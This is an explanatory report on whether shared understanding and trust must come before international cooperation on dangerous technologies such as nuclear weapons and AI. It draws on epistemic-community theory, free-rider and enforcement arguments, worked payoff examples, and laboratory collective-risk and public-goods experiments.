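# Can global cooperation keep pace with transformative technology, and must shared understanding come first?

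## The claim, the rival view and what each predicts

States, firms and publics cooperate internationally on dangerous technology to limit harms that none of them can prevent alone. The best-known efforts concern nuclear weapons, chemicals that thin the ozone layer, infectious disease, greenhouse gases and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these efforts worked and some did not, and scholars disagree about why. One school emphasizes what people know about a danger and whom they trust, while another emphasizes what each party stands to gain or lose and whether anyone can catch and punish cheating.

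If understanding and trust have to come first, effort should go into shared science, dialogue and education before treaties. If they don't, waiting for them wastes years that governments could use to set up inspections and penalties.

*Transformative technology* is technology whose effects on society or possible harms are on the scale of those of nuclear weapons or advanced AI. *Coordination capacity* is the ability of states, firms and publics to agree on joint action against a shared risk, carry it out and keep to it, soon enough to reduce that risk.

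### The claim, premise by premise

People who worry that coordination capacity is falling behind usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Some transformative technologies create risks that no state can manage alone.
2. Managing those risks takes joint action, and the action has to come in time.
3. Parties will not act jointly unless they hold a similar view of the danger and expect the others to act as well.
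4. Both the similar view and the expectation are now too scarce.

The conclusion is that people must build understanding and trust before any collective response can work. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that such risks exist or that they call for timely joint action, but people disagree about premise 3. Premise 4 may well be true, but it matters only if premise 3 is also true, because a lack of trust poses no special danger if states can cooperate without it.

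Premise 3 combines several ideas. *Shared understanding* means that the parties agree on what the danger is, what causes it and roughly what would reduce it. *Common knowledge* is more demanding, because it requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten governments can each be privately convinced that a danger is real but suspect that the other nine doubt it. They then have shared understanding without common knowledge, and all ten may fail to act.

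Trust also comes in two kinds. *Generalized trust*, which pollsters ask about, is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be relied on. *Particular trust* is the belief that a specific party will keep a specific kind of promise. A government may have a low opinion of a rival's character but still be confident that the rival will let inspectors into a certain factory, because refusing would do the rival too much harm. Writers who call for "more trust" between great powers often don't say which kind they mean, though how hard it is to build depends heavily on the kind.

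The claim also comes in different strengths. Shared understanding and trust might be *necessary* for any joint response, *sufficient* to produce one, or merely *helpful* in making one faster, deeper or more durable. The people who need the understanding might be experts, political leaders or whole populations. The claim that a few hundred specialists must roughly agree before governments can write a sensible treaty is far more modest than the claim that humanity must see the danger alike before governments can act, and it is easy to defend the first and then draw conclusions that follow only from the second.

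### Experts and uncertainty

The most careful academic version comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities: networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Members have four things in common:

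- values, which give them a reason to act at all;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is sound;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they think human welfare will gain.

A group must have all four to count as an epistemic community. On Haas's account, economists in general are a profession, while the Keynesians among them might form an epistemic community. A lobby has values and a policy goal but is not bound by agreed causal beliefs. Haas expected experts to withdraw from the debate if the evidence went against their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

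In this theory, experts gain influence because leaders are uncertain. Haas argued that on technical matters leaders often don't know their own states' interests, though much writing on international relations assumes they do. Success depends on what other states choose, and the consequences of acting can be only partly estimated. His example was a suspected threat to the ozone layer, which is invisible and seven to fifteen miles up, so ministers have no instinct about it. Leaders can go years without noticing the limits of their understanding, and often ask for help only after a shock or a crisis. The experts then explain causes and likely results, trace the links to other problems, help the state work out where its interest lies, and draft policies. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their influence outlasts the crisis. Leaders they have persuaded in one country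 go on to press leaders in others.

Haas came close to premise 3 when he wrote that states must reach some consensus on the nature and scope of a problem before they can agree on whether and how to tackle it together. But "some consensus" is a modest requirement, and his theory applies it only to experts and officials, so the public would not need to understand the ozone layer, for example, before states could agree to protect it.

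Haas did not think consensus was sufficient either. In the case of international commodity agreements, new knowledge led the parties to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the efforts then collapsed. He also accepted that the distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow expert advice, and that states have often reacted differently to the same expert consensus. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that shared understanding can do harm, citing Stephen Van Evera's work on the origins of the First World War. European general staffs before 1914 largely agreed that attacking first would win, and this shared belief contributed to millions of deaths.

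The evidence for the theory is thinner than its fame suggests. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cited Haas's essay and found that few of them identified an actual community by its four beliefs; most used the phrase loosely for any group of expert advisers. She also pointed to cases that count against the hopeful reading, such as disputes over growth hormones in cattle, where expert groups in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently and each side used its own experts to justify going its own way. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most studies looked at a single case, usually one about scientists, and proposed that more cohesive networks have more influence. That sensible hypothesis implies that the mere existence of an expert community tells us little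 about its influence. The network of ozone scientists, the case most often held up as a success, is examined separately below.

### The wisdom gap

A second source of the claim is broader and much looser. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, a web page that collects statements of the idea, defines the wisdom gap as a large and growing gap between humanity's technological capabilities and its individual and collective capacity to use them well. The best-known line comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote in 2012 of "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". Geoff Mulgan, a British policy scholar, and Rufus Pollock, an economist, argued in 2020 that technology and social complexity have both grown, so people face choices that demand more wisdom, and that the crises in climate and mental health are evidence that wisdom has not kept up. In *The Precipice*, published the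 same year, the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to human extinction. He argued that humanity's power to destroy itself has outrun its wisdom since the first atomic bomb, and that the danger will last until wisdom catches up or a catastrophe happens.

The people Life Itself quotes differ widely on what has lagged behind technology. Martin Luther King spoke of a poverty of the spirit. John F. Kennedy, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, spoke of how little progress people had made in "ordering our relations". Barack Obama, at Hiroshima in 2016, named human institutions and also called for a moral revolution. Wilson blamed both emotions and institutions. If institutions have lagged, the rival school agrees with the diagnosis and has been working on the remedy for sixty years. If the moral and emotional development of eight billion people has lagged, the remedy takes generations,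 and the argument offers little to anyone who needs a treaty this decade.

Technology and wisdom also have no common unit of measurement, so "growing" is an impression, and an old one. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann judged the globe dangerously small and its political units dangerously unstable for the explosive power that would exist by 1980, and he expected the crisis to go well beyond all earlier patterns by then. By 1980 there were many more warheads, but there had been no nuclear war. This doesn't refute him, since the world may have avoided one by luck, but nobody can use a gap of this kind to predict when a disaster will happen or to work out what would prevent it.

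In July 2026 the futurist David Wood published a more usable version of the claim in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, on his blog, dw2 (2026). He sees the central challenge as making sure that the collective capacity for coordination keeps pace with technology. He proposed three kinds of shared commitments: ethical ones about whose interests count, epistemic ones about evidence and correction, and ones about power and accountability. He says only that such commitments would make coexistence "much easier", which is the *helpful* version of the claim. A skeptic could accept most of this, since Wood also grants that a main job of markets, courts and scientific norms is to let strangers work together even when they dislike or distrust each other, and he warns against assuming that powerful actors will accept limits merely because the limits are reasonable.

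### The rival view

The skeptics' case starts with the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in large groups will not necessarily band together to pursue a common interest, as was commonly assumed in the 1960s. What they want is typically a *public good*, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. Each member therefore does best by *free riding*, or enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Rational, self-interested people will not contribute unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for doing so. Olson added that this holds "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good" and about how to achieve it.

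That clause, written decades before the present debate, directly contradicts the view that shared understanding is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identifies the structure as a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, noted that Olson's argument came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis".

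Olson made an exception for small groups. Their members, he thought, may well contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them all, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share while the smaller ones contribute less. The world has some two hundred states, but only a handful have large nuclear arsenals, and only a handful could build the most advanced AI. For some dangers, then, the relevant group may be small enough to avoid the worst of the free-riding Olson predicted in large groups.

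Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), began with the same self-interested states but reached a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that institutions make bargaining easier, inform each state about what the others are doing, and keep the parties dealing with one another so that a reputation for reliability becomes worth having. In his account, institutions produce particular trust, which doesn't have to exist beforehand. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since, as Haas pointed out, Keohane allowed that states may learn to recalculate their interests. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, describes theorists' standard answer to global public goods as institutions that solve the free-rider problem, and challenges that model for climate change.

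Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, asks what a treaty must contain for self-interested states to join it and keep to it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty must enforce both compliance by the states that have signed and participation by those that would rather not sign. People tend to overlook the problem of participation. Barrett suggested trade restrictions as one possible tool but acknowledged that potent ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. In a set of slides, Barrett (2016) described the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and very good at coordination. He advised writing agreements that rely only on coordination, so that each country wants to join once enough others have.

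Optimists can reply that states mostly keep their treaties, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this observation but disputed what optimists inferred from it. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, aid and openness over sanctions.

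Their rejoinder began with an analogy. A school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsal is a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less may choose easier music. States choose treaties in much the same way, and a state that promises only what it was going to do anyway will have a perfect record of compliance. The more important measure is an agreement's *depth*, which Downs and colleagues defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

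They backed this with a model of two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the deal. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. They also found some support in history. The SALT II arms agreement left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, governments had used authorized sanctions only once under the old GATT rules, but when they agreed on much deeper liberalization, they also made retaliation nearly automatic under the new World Trade Organization. When an agreement did impose real limits, as the naval treaty of the 1920s did, parties cheated on purpose. The treaty capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, and two American ones were closer to 36,000.

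This argument has weaknesses. Downs and colleagues conceded that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. They replied that the Soviet Union had become a different country, so the cuts were less of a departure than they looked. That may be right, but the argument then depends heavily on a guess about what states would have done without the treaties. The larger problem is that both schools can explain a shortage of deep treaties. States may avoid them because enforcement is lacking or because they disagree about the danger.

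### Ten countries and a bill of 5

A worked example shows where understanding and trust could matter and where they could not. Ten countries face a common problem. Each can pay 5 to give every country, itself included, a benefit of 1, so each payment yields 10 in total.

| How many others pay | Net result if a country pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

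If all ten countries pay, each ends up 5 ahead. But whatever the others do, a country is 4 better off keeping its money. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge doesn't solve it. All ten can know the whole table, and know that the others know it, and each is still better off not paying. Trust may even make things worse, since a selfish government that is sure its nine partners will pay can expect to gain 9 by keeping its money.

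Now change the danger. Each country will lose 20 unless all ten pay 5. Let *p* be the chance, in one government's opinion, that all nine others will pay. If it pays, it expects to lose 5 + 20(1 − *p*). If it refuses, it loses 20 for certain. Paying is better when

5 + 20(1 − *p*) < 20, that is, when *p* > 0.25.

The one-in-four chance required is the chance that nine separate governments all pay. If they decide independently and each pays with probability *q*, then *q* to the ninth power must exceed 0.25, so *q* must exceed about 86 percent. This is an *assurance game*, in which each party wants to cooperate if and only if it expects enough others to do so. Particular trust decides the outcome. With the same danger and the same bill, everybody pays at 90 percent confidence in each partner, and nobody pays at 80 percent.

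Common knowledge matters here too. Suppose all ten governments understand the danger and would pay if they believed the others understood it too, but each puts the chance that any given partner understands at 80 percent. Each then puts the chance that all nine understand at about 13 percent, well below the 25 percent it needs before it will pay. So no government pays and all of them lose 20, even though they all understand the danger.

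So premise 3 is true of some dangers and false of others, depending on how the harm comes about. Economists call the case in which every player must contribute a weakest-link game. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, used it to analyze the control of infection across borders. They warned that coordination is not trivial even among identical players, and argued that countries that differ also face a cooperation problem. The helpful structure is also fragile. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a known threshold for catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies can turn it back.

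Suppose the same ten countries don't know how many payments will avert a loss of 20 each, and each payment only lowers the chance of that loss by ten percentage points. A country that pays 5 then reduces its own expected loss by 2 and the group's by 20. All ten would be better off if everyone paid, but a country acting in its own interest won't pay. The next section reports experiments that tested this prediction with real people. The prediction should worry anyone who hopes that science will bring states together, because an honest scientific consensus about a new technology will often be that nobody knows where the threshold is.

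### Playing again, and getting caught

States rarely meet only once. Go back to the table and let the ten countries play it every year, under a simple rule: everyone pays until somebody cheats, and once the others detect it, cooperation ends for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a government gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. A country that always pays gets 5 a year, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. A country that cheats gets 9 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good when

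5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, that is, when δ ≥ 4/9.

Nearly any government that cares about the future passes that test. To cooperate, these countries need to expect to deal with one another again and to notice what the others do, but they don't need goodwill.

The noticing is where the trouble starts. Suppose that a cheat goes undetected for *k* years and collects 9 in each of them. The condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ 4/9.

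With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation holds if cheating goes undetected for seven years, which gives 0.478, just above the required 0.444, but fails at eight years, which gives 0.430. The countries' values, knowledge and intentions are the same in both cases. A less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.8, will cheat if it can hide it for four years. *Verification*, which means using inspection, monitoring or data to check that parties keep their promises, therefore has to be quick as well as accurate, and a slow inspectorate may do little to prevent cheating. The speed required depends on the technology, and AI moves very quickly.

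Trust still matters to some extent, because the rule works only if each country believes that the others are following it. If a government thinks that its partners will never pay, or will keep paying no matter who cheats, it should keep its money. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, but each country has to believe that the others are ready to retaliate, which is not what people usually mean by trust.

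It is doubtful that the others would end cooperation when one country cheats, because the remaining nine can still net 4 each by carrying on among themselves and would get nothing by stopping. They therefore have a strong reason to tolerate the cheating, and the cheat knows it. This is a small example of Barrett's participation problem, which inspections cannot solve because a country that openly refuses to join has nothing to hide. Some real agreements do include the drastic rule of ending cooperation for everyone after a violation. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes one such agreement on a shared natural resource. If the parties cannot agree on a remedy after a violation, any one of them can give notice, and the whole agreement lapses for everyone nine months later. The chapter argues that all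 parties have a strong incentive to comply because all would lose if the agreement lapsed.

### What would count against each view

The two schools make different predictions about real events, and the three strengths of the claim fail in different ways.

| Version of the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Shared understanding and trust are necessary | States mounted a joint response and kept to it while one or both were missing |
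| They are sufficient | Both were present, and the response still failed or never came |
| They are helpful | With similar stakes and similar checking, parties that had more of them did no better |

A single clear case can refute the claim that shared understanding is necessary for cooperation, or the claim that it is sufficient. The claim that it helps is harder to refute, because testing it requires comparing episodes, and no two episodes match in everything else. The rival view would be seriously weakened if states had made deep cuts over many years, despite a strong temptation to cheat, with nobody checking and nobody able to punish. It would also be weakened if changes in understanding or trust regularly altered what states did while the payoffs and inspections stayed the same.

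Throughout this report, trust counts as a possible cause only if it existed before the agreement, because trust often grows out of successful cooperation. "Shared understanding" means agreement on the danger, its cause and its rough remedy. A looser definition would fit every treaty, since parties that sign a document always agree on something. A treaty counts as a response only to the extent that states acted differently than they would have without it.

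The sections after the laboratory evidence put the same five questions to seven real episodes:

1. Who understood the danger, and when? Experts, leaders and populations may have quite different dates.
2. How much trust was there, of which kind, and between whom?
3. What did each party stand to gain or lose by acting, and by leaving the work to others?
4. Who checked that the parties kept their promises, and who could make a violator pay?
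5. How long did the response take? *Response time* has two parts: from the first credible warning to a binding agreement, and from the agreement to a measurable effect.

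## What laboratory games show about shared knowledge and trust

In a laboratory game, experimenters invent the danger, so they can change what the players know about it and keep everything else the same. This is a small-scale version of rerunning the ozone negotiations without the science, which historians can't do. Since 2008, economists, psychologists and biologists have used such games to test a prediction from the ten-country example, that self-interested parties will pay to avert a disaster if they know exactly how much it takes, but not otherwise.

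### Six players and a climate fund

The German biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published the original collective-risk game in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which needs to reach €120 by the end, or €20 per player. If the group reaches the target, the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing what they have left, depending on the version, and they know the risk from the start. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 percent version, most of the original groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at the highest risk.

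Players at the two lower risks had no financial reason to reach the target, so their failures matter less than they seem to. If a group pays the €120, its players keep an average of €20 each. If it pays nothing, they keep an average of €20 at a 50 percent risk, €36 at 10 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Players at the 90 percent risk therefore had a lot to gain from cooperating, and they all knew the rules, yet half of their groups still failed.

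Milinski's groups had no way to talk. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, ran nearly the same game but let players propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. Players who missed the target also lost 90 percent of their remaining money for certain, which was the same loss on average as in Milinski's game. The proposals were not binding, but all ten groups reached the €120 target, seven of them exactly. Because the loss was also certain, the comparison with Milinski's groups doesn't isolate the effect of the proposals.

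Other experiments also suggest that communication helps groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes a 2011 study by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing, which left the second three richer. When players then made their own choices without communicating, groups kept to that unequal pattern. When players could announce non-binding pledges, the rich ones signaled that they would make up the difference, the poor ones believed them, and far more groups avoided disaster. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on committed free riders.

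Non-binding communication works here because this is an assurance game, in which a promise to pay is believable. When a screen shows everyone all the proposals, the players' private willingness to pay becomes common knowledge.

### Ten players and 150 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran the experiment most directly relevant to shared understanding, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and split them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of a game. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

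Each player gets €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed pays each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributes fewer than 150 chips, every player loses €15. Players also get a separate €20 that they can't spend, so that no student goes home in debt. Before choosing, each player proposes a total for the group and pledges a personal contribution. Everybody sees the proposals and pledges, but neither is binding. The players then choose their real contributions once, all at the same time.

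Without the €15 loss, this would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because even a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5, though the group as a whole gets 50. The threat of that loss, with a known threshold, makes it an assurance game, in which a player does better to contribute if the others do, but not if nobody else does. If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6 and the group just reaches 150. A player who then buys nothing saves €6 but gives up 75 cents of income from the project and loses €15, because the group falls short. If nobody else contributes, one player's 20 chips can't prevent the loss, so buying them wastes money.

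In the second version, players know the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel sets between €10 and €20. This uncertainty should make little difference, since dropping out saves a player a net €5.25, less than the smallest possible loss.

The third version fixes the loss at €15, and a spin of the wheel sets the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, plus the usual 5 cents, so a chip brings its buyer 20 cents and the group of ten €2. An expensive chip costs €1. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but no selfish player will buy an expensive one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. In the fourth version, both the loss and the threshold are uncertain.

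| What players did not know | Average proposal for the group (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Only four of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold contributed more than 100 chips, and even the best of them faced an 80 percent chance of disaster. When only the threshold was uncertain, players pledged an average of about 16 chips each, or 158 per group, but the groups contributed half of that. About 82 percent of these players gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known. Afterwards, most players in the known-threshold games said they had proposed whatever was best for the group, while most of those in the uncertain-threshold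 games said they had wanted to sound realistic or to get other people to contribute.

In each of the two groups that failed when nothing was hidden, one player gave far less than he or she had pledged, and all ten lost as a result.

These results are an unusually clean counterexample to the claim that shared understanding is *sufficient* for cooperation. The players had read the rules, answered test questions and played five practice rounds. Their average guesses about the threshold matched its true expected value, so misjudging the risk does not explain their failure to cooperate. They agreed on the danger, its cause and its remedy, and they knew that the others had the same instructions, but cooperation still collapsed. The experiment does not show whether shared understanding is *necessary*. Barrett and Dannenberg explained the danger to everybody in every version, so they did not test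 whether people who disagree about a danger can still act together.

A companion paper also gives some support to the *helpful* version. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) added a game with no disaster. Groups gave 49 chips on average, against 77 when they faced a disaster at an unknown threshold. A selfish player should give nothing in either case. Knowing that there was a disaster threshold made people give more, although not nearly enough to avoid the disaster.

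### How much uncertainty is too much

If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, then better science might fix it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how good the science would have to be. Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide. An extra chip then lowers the chance of a €15 loss by 1/*R*, and it costs the buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. Buying it makes sense if

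15/*R* ≥ 0.95, that is, when *R* ≤ 15.8.

Cooperation in this game should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and fail at a range of 20. The experiment tested five ranges, all centered on 150, with ten groups for each.

| Threshold (chips) | Outcome | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 were sure to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
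| 140 to 160 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 of 10 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Behavior changed almost exactly where the formula said it would. (The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of 2012 down to the one group with a 7 percent chance, so they are probably the same students and shouldn't count as a replication.)

The dividing line of 15.8 chips is specific to this game, so it doesn't show that science must locate a threshold to within a few percent before anyone will act. The acceptable range grows in proportion to the loss. If disaster cost each player €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would leave an assurance game. A government that expects a disaster to be total should therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Dannenberg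 and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Michael McBride that fits this, in which uncertainty about the threshold reduced cooperation when the public good was worth little and could increase it when the good was worth more. But the government making the decision has to see the loss as large. A catastrophe that it thinks unlikely, or expects to fall on its successors, counts for less.

The students in Magdeburg also played only once, while states deal with one another for decades. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore tested 240 people at an Australian university in the ten-round game with six players. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster when the threshold was known to be $120, and a 42 percent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Part of the improvement over the near-zero result in the one-shot game is arithmetic. With a range that started at zero, every dollar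 raised the chance of avoiding disaster, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg made no difference. Contributions, which are a fairer comparison, fell by about 15 percent in Australia and by half in Germany. Uncertainty may therefore reduce cooperation without making it collapse when people can watch each other and adjust.

Two other sets of groups in the Australian study began with the full uncertainty and received a surprise warning halfway through. In one set, learning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not improve the chance of safety, which was 38 percent. In the other, learning that it lay between $108 and $132 sharply increased contributions and raised the chance of safety to 61 percent, although with ten groups in each set the difference in chances was not statistically significant. An extra $2 from each player would have made this second set of groups completely safe,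 but only two of the ten raised enough. Most aimed for the middle of the range and accepted roughly even odds of safety.

Players in the games so far knew the odds, but nobody knows them for a new technology. Dannenberg and colleagues compared ordinary risk with *ambiguity*, meaning that the odds are unknown. In all their uncertain versions, the threshold was one of thirteen amounts from €0 to €240. Two versions showed players how likely each amount was. In one of the ambiguous versions, a student in another room set the odds by spreading 50 balls over a blank grid. She didn't know what the balls were for, and even the experimenters didn't know the odds. If the threshold had been €120, four of the twenty groups that knew the odds would have reached it, compared with one of the twenty that didn't know them.

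That gap is small, and most of the damage had already come from not knowing the threshold. When players knew the odds, groups that proposed higher contributions at the start went on to contribute more. Under ambiguity, proposals had no significant relationship with contributions, and players took their cue from each other's first payments instead. In one version, a group that put in €6 in the first round finished with €26, and another that put in €14 finished with €118. When players don't know the odds, an early, visible contribution seems to encourage later contributions more than a promise does.

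### Punishment in sixteen cities

Several research teams have run the same games in many countries to see whether trust and social norms change the outcome. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one such study, with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Groups of four played for ten rounds. In each round, players received 20 tokens each and could keep them or invest them in a project that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. Keeping everything was the selfish choice, but if all four players invested everything, each would receive 32 tokens.

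In half of the experiment, players could also punish each other after seeing who had given what. A player had to spend one token to take three from somebody else. Earlier studies, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, had found that punishment reliably raises cooperation, because free riders contribute more after being punished. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20, in seven of the cities.

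| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When players could not punish each other, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston. A large gap opened only when they could. In some cities, players punished people who had given as much as or more than themselves about as harshly as they punished free riders. The most likely reason is revenge, since players who had just lost tokens tended to punish in return and could guess that the generous members were responsible. Contributions were lower in cities where players punished equal or more generous contributors more heavily, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In five of the sixteen cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise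 contributions.

This result is awkward for skeptics, whose remedy for free riding is to punish cheats. The same penalties at the same price worked very well in one place and not at all in another, because people differed in whether they agreed on who deserved to be punished. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries where the rule of law was weak and where citizens were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Treaty sanctions are different in some ways, since they come from a known sender under published rules, and players in these games never learned who had punished them. But a state that retaliates against whoever sanctions it is acting much like the players who punished cooperators.

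### Compatriots and foreigners

Every group in that study came from a single city, so the results concern trust among strangers who share a country. Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested cooperation across borders in 2009, with adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Participants could keep a token, put it in a local account or put it in a world account. A token in the local account returned half a token to each of four local people, while a token in the world account returned a quarter of a token to each of twelve people, most of them abroad. The world account so produced the most in total but returned the least to the giver.

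People from more globalized countries and people with more international lives gave more to the world account relative to the local one. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* explains this link by people's sense of belonging to a wider group. In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) found that people who identified with humanity as a whole were no less attached to local and national goals.

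The researchers could not assign globalization to people, so cooperative people may be the ones who seek out foreign contacts. Buchan finds it more plausible that the contacts come first, according to National Geographic's *Globalisation increases cooperation at an international scale*. The study also covered only six countries, which is very few for a claim about countries. Cognition and Culture's blog post on the study, *The future of human cooperation*, describes it in the rest of its title as "some minuscule evidence", which is harsh but hard to dismiss.

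Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, with 18,411 people. Each made twelve decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, always with a new partner and without learning what the partner had done. They began with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average local wage, and any unit they gave away doubled in value for the partner. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner from one of sixteen countries, or someone whose nationality was not stated.

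On average, people gave away 41 percent of their units, and they gave more to compatriots. This preference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and had the same direction in the other three. It was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations overall, 0.23 in the United States, 0.38 in China and 0.05 in Peru. It appeared to come from favoring one's own side rather than from wanting to disadvantage foreigners. People also expected more generosity from compatriots, and those expectations were associated with the favoritism. The quality of a country's institutions did not predict how strong the preference was.

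That last finding means that even where courts are excellent and citizens are trusting, people favor their compatriots over foreigners about as much as people do anywhere else. Building trust at home is therefore unlikely to make people especially willing to help other countries. But a bias this small doesn't seem to be what stops governments from signing treaties. People differed far more from others in their own country than national averages differed from one another.

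The study also did not cover the relationships that worry diplomats most. The sixteen possible foreign partners included Americans, Indians and Germans, but no Russians or mainland Chinese. No American could therefore have been paired with a mainland Chinese partner, although a Chinese participant might have been paired with an American. All of this measures something close to generalized trust, not the particular trust that an arms treaty needs.

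### Which comes first

People in well-governed countries tend to be more trusting and more honest, but that correlation alone doesn't show whether good institutions cause this or result from it. The claim that trust must come first depends heavily on the answer.

The strongest evidence that incentives produce trust comes from the chip game. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned their students to the four versions at random, so the groups can't have differed much in character beforehand, and the students reported similar general attitudes. Yet those who knew the threshold trusted each other more during the game and gave trust more weight in their decisions, because each could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. A change in the payoffs created particular trust within an hour. Even in the groups that failed, most players didn't feel betrayed, presumably because they had expected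 no better.

Two other studies suggest that the effect can outlast the game. In 2017 Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand had Americans play a repeated public goods game under a central authority that punished free riding either effectively or hardly at all. Those who had played under the effective authority then gave more money to a stranger in a separate task where nobody could punish them, but they were no more willing to punish other people's selfishness.

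In 2016, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz reported a related pattern across 23 countries. Young people rolled a die in private and received money according to the number they reported. They lied more in countries that had scored badly for corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, when the participants were too young to have had any part in it. The timing helps to rule out the participants' own dishonesty as a cause of those scores, but they grew up with their country's culture as well as its government, and either could have taught them to be less honest.

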